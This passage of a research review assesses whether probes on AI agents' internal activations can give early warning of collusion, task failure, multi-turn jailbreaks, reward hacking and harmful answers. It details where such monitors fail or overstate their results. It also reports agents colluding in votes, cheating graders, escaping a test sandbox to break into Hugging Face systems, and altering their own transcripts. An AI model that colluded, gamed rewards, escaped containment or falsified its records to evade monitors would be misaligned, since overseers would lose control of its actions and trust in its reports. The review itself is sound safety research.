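The best probe far outperformed the text monitors, but in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The public text therefore held little evidence, and the comparison mostly measures the value of access to hidden information. The probe also outperformed a word-frequency classifier that read the private prompts, because the probe detected the instruction in unfamiliar wordings. Mohsin and Rahman concede that a monitor with access to the prompts would see the instruction.

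The refusers in the table are agents that receive the same instruction plus a note that they have decided not to follow it. With the instruction in the context, the best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUC 1.00). Mohsin and Rahman then removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages, and the AUC fell to 0.61. The probe was mainly detecting the instruction and the note. It also flagged 59% of the episodes in which colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

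A live version of the monitor, which raised an alarm when any agent's newest score crossed a calibrated threshold, caught 93% of collusion attempts and raised false alarms in 0.8% of the other episodes. Its median delay was zero because it usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived. This is a real change point, but it marks a change in the agent's input rather than the agent's decision to collude. The alarm would be useful if an attacker had planted the instruction, but much less useful if the operator had written it.

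To look for the decision to collude itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUC of 0.73. Used as an alarm at the 1% limit, the probe detected 45% of attempts, and adding more examples of agents that joined did not help.

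They also fine-tuned a collusive goal into the weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The best probe separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUC of 0.995. The AUC was 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, which is good evidence that activations can reveal something before the public text does. But with the old threshold, the probe raised false alarms in 21% of the groups with honest fine-tuning and 28% of those without fine-tuning. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the groups with the collusive goal.

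Scoring after the vote can also inflate results. A rule that only checks for votes for the target had an AUC of 0.990 on successful attempts after the vote, but before the vote there are no votes to check. The language model judges' AUC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A classifier given only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size had an AUC of 0.883 for separating colluders from ordinary agents, but 0.542 for separating them from refusers. A probe tested only against ordinary agents could therefore score well for reasons unrelated to collusion.

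### Does the probe see the failure or the task?

In 2026, *Goal-Drift Probes* reported that a linear probe on an agent's activations predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUC of 0.989. The agent used Qwen2.5 7B to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The probe did far better than baselines that used behaviour, random projections of the activations or shuffled labels. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.98 on Llama 3 8B, and 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected Qwen runs.

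Step number could explain some of this, because runs that fail by using up their steps are always long, while successful runs can end early. The researchers subtracted the part of the activations that step number could predict linearly, and the AUC stayed at 0.939 or higher in every layer. This subtraction could miss a nonlinear relationship, but step number is unlikely to explain the whole result.

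It is harder to rule out that the probe scored well by recognising tasks on which the agent usually fails, because the activations also revealed which task the agent was doing, with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. The probe's AUC averaged 0.99 on types of task left out of training, so it can't have relied on memorising the task types, but it could still be responding to signs of difficulty that many tasks share.

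An operator can also identify the point "three steps before failure" only after the run has failed. A live monitor has to score every step of every run, and this AUC does not measure the monitor's false-alarm rate or detection delay.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built an alarm that an operator could run live. Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters attempted crafting tasks in TextCraft and shopping tasks in WebShop, with 800 runs per model in each environment. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the activation at the last token of the agent's action and estimates how likely the run is to fail. If the estimate exceeds that round's threshold, the software stops the run. Ruan and colleagues choose the six thresholds together so that a preset share of the runs that would have succeeded pass all six checks.

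With a target of 90% of successful runs surviving, the alarm saved 60.2% of the generated tokens in the best TextCraft case and 54.9% in the best WebShop case. The actual share stayed close to the target in every setting. A separate certificate, based on successful runs not used to choose the thresholds, can guarantee the target.

Another comparison used activations and behaviour from the same rounds, with the same limit on false alarms. With 95% of successful runs left to finish, the activation probe saved 41.6% of tokens for one model on WebShop, while a behaviour monitor saved 9.9%. Across the experiments, behaviour became informative only around the third or fourth round, while the probe for one model on TextCraft had an AUC of 0.86 after the first.

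The behavioural monitor was a weak baseline, however, because it used the number of tokens, their average log-probability and a count of error messages, but did not read the agent's output or the task. A monitor that reads text may be able to predict failure before the agent starts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work predicted success on a set of software problems from the problem statements alone, with an AUC of 0.786.

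A monitor can get a high AUC without watching the run. In one example, an agent attempted two software tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. If a predictor gives every attempt at a task that task's failure rate, its AUC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, because every attempt gets the same score. Only the AUC within a task measures whether a monitor can tell which attempt is going wrong. In the datasets studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the usual AUC compare attempts at different tasks or by different models.

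Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from two open models that had attempted 500 software tasks ten times each. They read the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the AUC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, barely above chance. The activations did identify the code repository almost perfectly. When the researchers pooled all tasks, a baseline that used only token position and number of turns beat the best probe for one model, but this baseline was also at chance within tasks.

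These results cast doubt on the early signal that Ruan and colleagues found. They kept training and test tasks separate, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from detecting difficult ones. But the two studies used different models and environments, and nobody has run the within-task test on the TextCraft and WebShop probes or on the goal-drift probes.

The within-task result is also weak evidence about failures that start late. If an agent goes wrong at turn 200, there is no reason to expect its activations at turn 10 to show it. On another set of software tasks, in runs that all lasted at least ten turns, a predictor that used only the text and actions had a within-task AUC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. To test a change-point monitor, researchers would have to mark when each failure began and compare activations before and after that point with those from successful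 attempts at the same task.

### Attacks that develop over several turns

An attacker may start a conversation innocently, steer it towards a forbidden subject, and only then make the harmful request. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, looked for this pattern in the activations of four models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. After each user message, the monitor records one activation v_t. It then calculates five features:

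- the distance d_t from the previous activation
- the cosine similarity of the two activations
- the total distance travelled so far, C_t = d₂ + … + d_t
- the change in distance since the last turn, d_t − d_{t−1}
- the mean distance per turn, C_t/(t − 1)

A classifier takes these five numbers and the activation itself as input, and flags the conversation if its estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 at any turn. On synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the five numbers raised the detection rate from 76.2% to 93.8%, with false alarms in 3.5% of benign conversations.

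A classifier trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of benign conversations in a collection of real chats. Kulkarni retrained it on a mixture of synthetic conversations, real chats and a safety benchmark. The best version detected 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false alarms on new conversations from the same three sources. When Kulkarni left the real chats out of training, the false alarm rate on them rose to 100%. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that false alarms will stay at or below 2.4% on kinds of conversation missing from the training data.

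Kulkarni measured delay, which few of these studies do. In the original synthetic attacks, the monitor raised the alarm before the first openly harmful turn in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. In attacks whose steering phase averaged 6.7 turns instead of 1.9, that share rose to between 66% and 83%, and the alarm came 1.2 to 1.6 turns early on average.

It is less clear that a text monitor would have warned later. Lakera Guard, a commercial text filter, flagged steering turns 1.8 times as often as benign ones, while for Kulkarni's monitor the ratio was 14.9. But Kulkarni's monitor was trained on labelled steering turns, and Lakera Guard was an off-the-shelf product. The labels for the real chats came from OpenAI's moderation system, which reads the text of each message, so on those chats an activation monitor could at best agree with a text monitor about when the attack began.

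Conversation length may also contribute. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features because it could let the classifier recognise attacks by their position, and detection improved by 1.2 percentage points. But the turn number can still be recovered from the remaining features, because the total distance divided by the mean distance is exactly t − 1 at turn t. Kulkarni also cut off the training conversations at 4,096 tokens. The total distance never falls, so in an agent run with thousands of steps it would eventually exceed any value in the training conversations, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

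### Reward hacking during generation

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, such as by cheating a test. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary answers and reward hacks. They trained classifiers to tell whether an activation came from a version trained only on ordinary answers or one trained only on reward hacks, and also tested the classifiers on versions trained on both.

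The classifiers score every token, but the monitor averages the scores over the whole answer, or over the whole reasoning if there is any, and flags an average of 0.5 or more. It therefore decides only at the end of that text, and Wilhelm and colleagues did not measure a detection delay. They judged the monitor by its agreement with GPT-4o, which read the finished answers, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. Because they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, the experiment could not show whether monitoring activations is more accurate than reading the text.

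During reasoning, Llama's token scores started high and fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A CUSUM built to detect a lasting increase might detect Qwen's pattern, but Llama's has no initial period of normal scores to use as a baseline. The tendency to cheat was in the weights from the first token, so it may be better to use a monitor to classify the model than to detect when it changed.

Reward-hacking activations may also be a poor guide to what an agent does next. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) placed such models in a version of ALFWorld that offers ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to be finished. They used information from one step to predict whether the next action would be bad, and scored the predictions by average precision, which for random guesses equals the share of bad actions. For Qwen, activation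 scores alone improved on random guessing by 0.020, token entropy alone by 0.102, and both combined with the agent's situation by 0.164.

Activations were more useful for predicting explicit cheating, with a gain of 0.109 on their own and 0.131 with entropy. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest activation-based risk would catch 68% of the cheating actions one step ahead. But only about one flag in 12 would be correct, because only about 2.5% of steps led to cheating. The version of Qwen trained entirely on reward hacks had the highest average activation score, yet the version trained on half as many cheated more often, in 45% of its actions. A high score can reflect a tendency to cheat that appears only when the agent has an opportunity.

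Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect the hacking in real time. Such probes can still be useful, but they give early warning only if the signal comes before the hacking.

### Harm that the written reasoning does not show

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, which gives a text monitor a chance to intervene. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations predict a harmful answer better than this text does. Across seven models, the reasoning appeared safe but the answer was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

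Their probe updates its estimate at every token of the prompt and the reasoning. A probe that read only the current token was too erratic to follow, with its estimate moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The researchers therefore kept a running maximum of each number in the probe's internal representation. This raised the average AUC across all models and kinds of training data from 0.72 to 0.925. Language models that read the reasoning had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.88.

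This comparison is close to the one an operator needs, since both monitors predict the answer before the model writes it. However, the probe also used activations from the user's request, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe giving the judges only the reasoning. Some of the probe's advantage may come from that extra information. The probe caught about 40% of the cases where safe-looking reasoning preceded a harmful answer, with false alarms limited to 5%. A second classifier that used the full sequence of the probe's estimates did about as well.

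How early the warning came depended on the task. Predictions of harmful answers improved gradually as the model wrote more reasoning. Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end. A signal that early could reflect the difficulty of the problem, since the model may not have made a mistake yet. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Bulut in which activations predicted correct answers well across different problems, but barely better than chance across attempts at the same problem.

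Activations had a modest advantage in other comparisons. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe detected failures better than the strongest baseline that didn't use activations, but by less than the margin the study required. Gao's activation probes improved on observable information for high-stakes requests and refusals, but not for planted instructions.

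### Long runs and monitors in use

A search of arXiv found no study that runs a calibrated sequential alarm on activations across long agent runs. The alarm by Ruan and colleagues comes closest, but their runs last at most 20 rounds and the alarm can go off only in the first six. It also compares each round's newest score with a threshold and does not accumulate evidence across rounds. The committees that Mohsin and Rahman monitored met for only four rounds.

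Separate thresholds for every step would be hard to certify on long runs. If an operator divided a 5% false-alarm limit equally among the 2,347 steps of the median SWE-Marathon run, each threshold could stop only about one successful run in 47,000. Certifying each of these thresholds with 95% confidence would take about 140,000 successful runs, compared with 59 for a single threshold calibrated on whole runs.

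For now, evidence from a real incident is stronger for monitoring the written record than for monitoring internal states. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a report on the breach quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is a reconstruction, since the monitor was not running at the time.

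The written record can also be unreliable. Henry reports that the agents researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach and found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, so the incident provides no evidence about whether a probe would have raised the alarm earlier.

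Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An observer who reads only the text then sees less of the work that leads to an action, which makes a good probe more valuable even if the full input remains visible.

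Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Anthropic's interpretability team now lists monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words as one of its main research directions.
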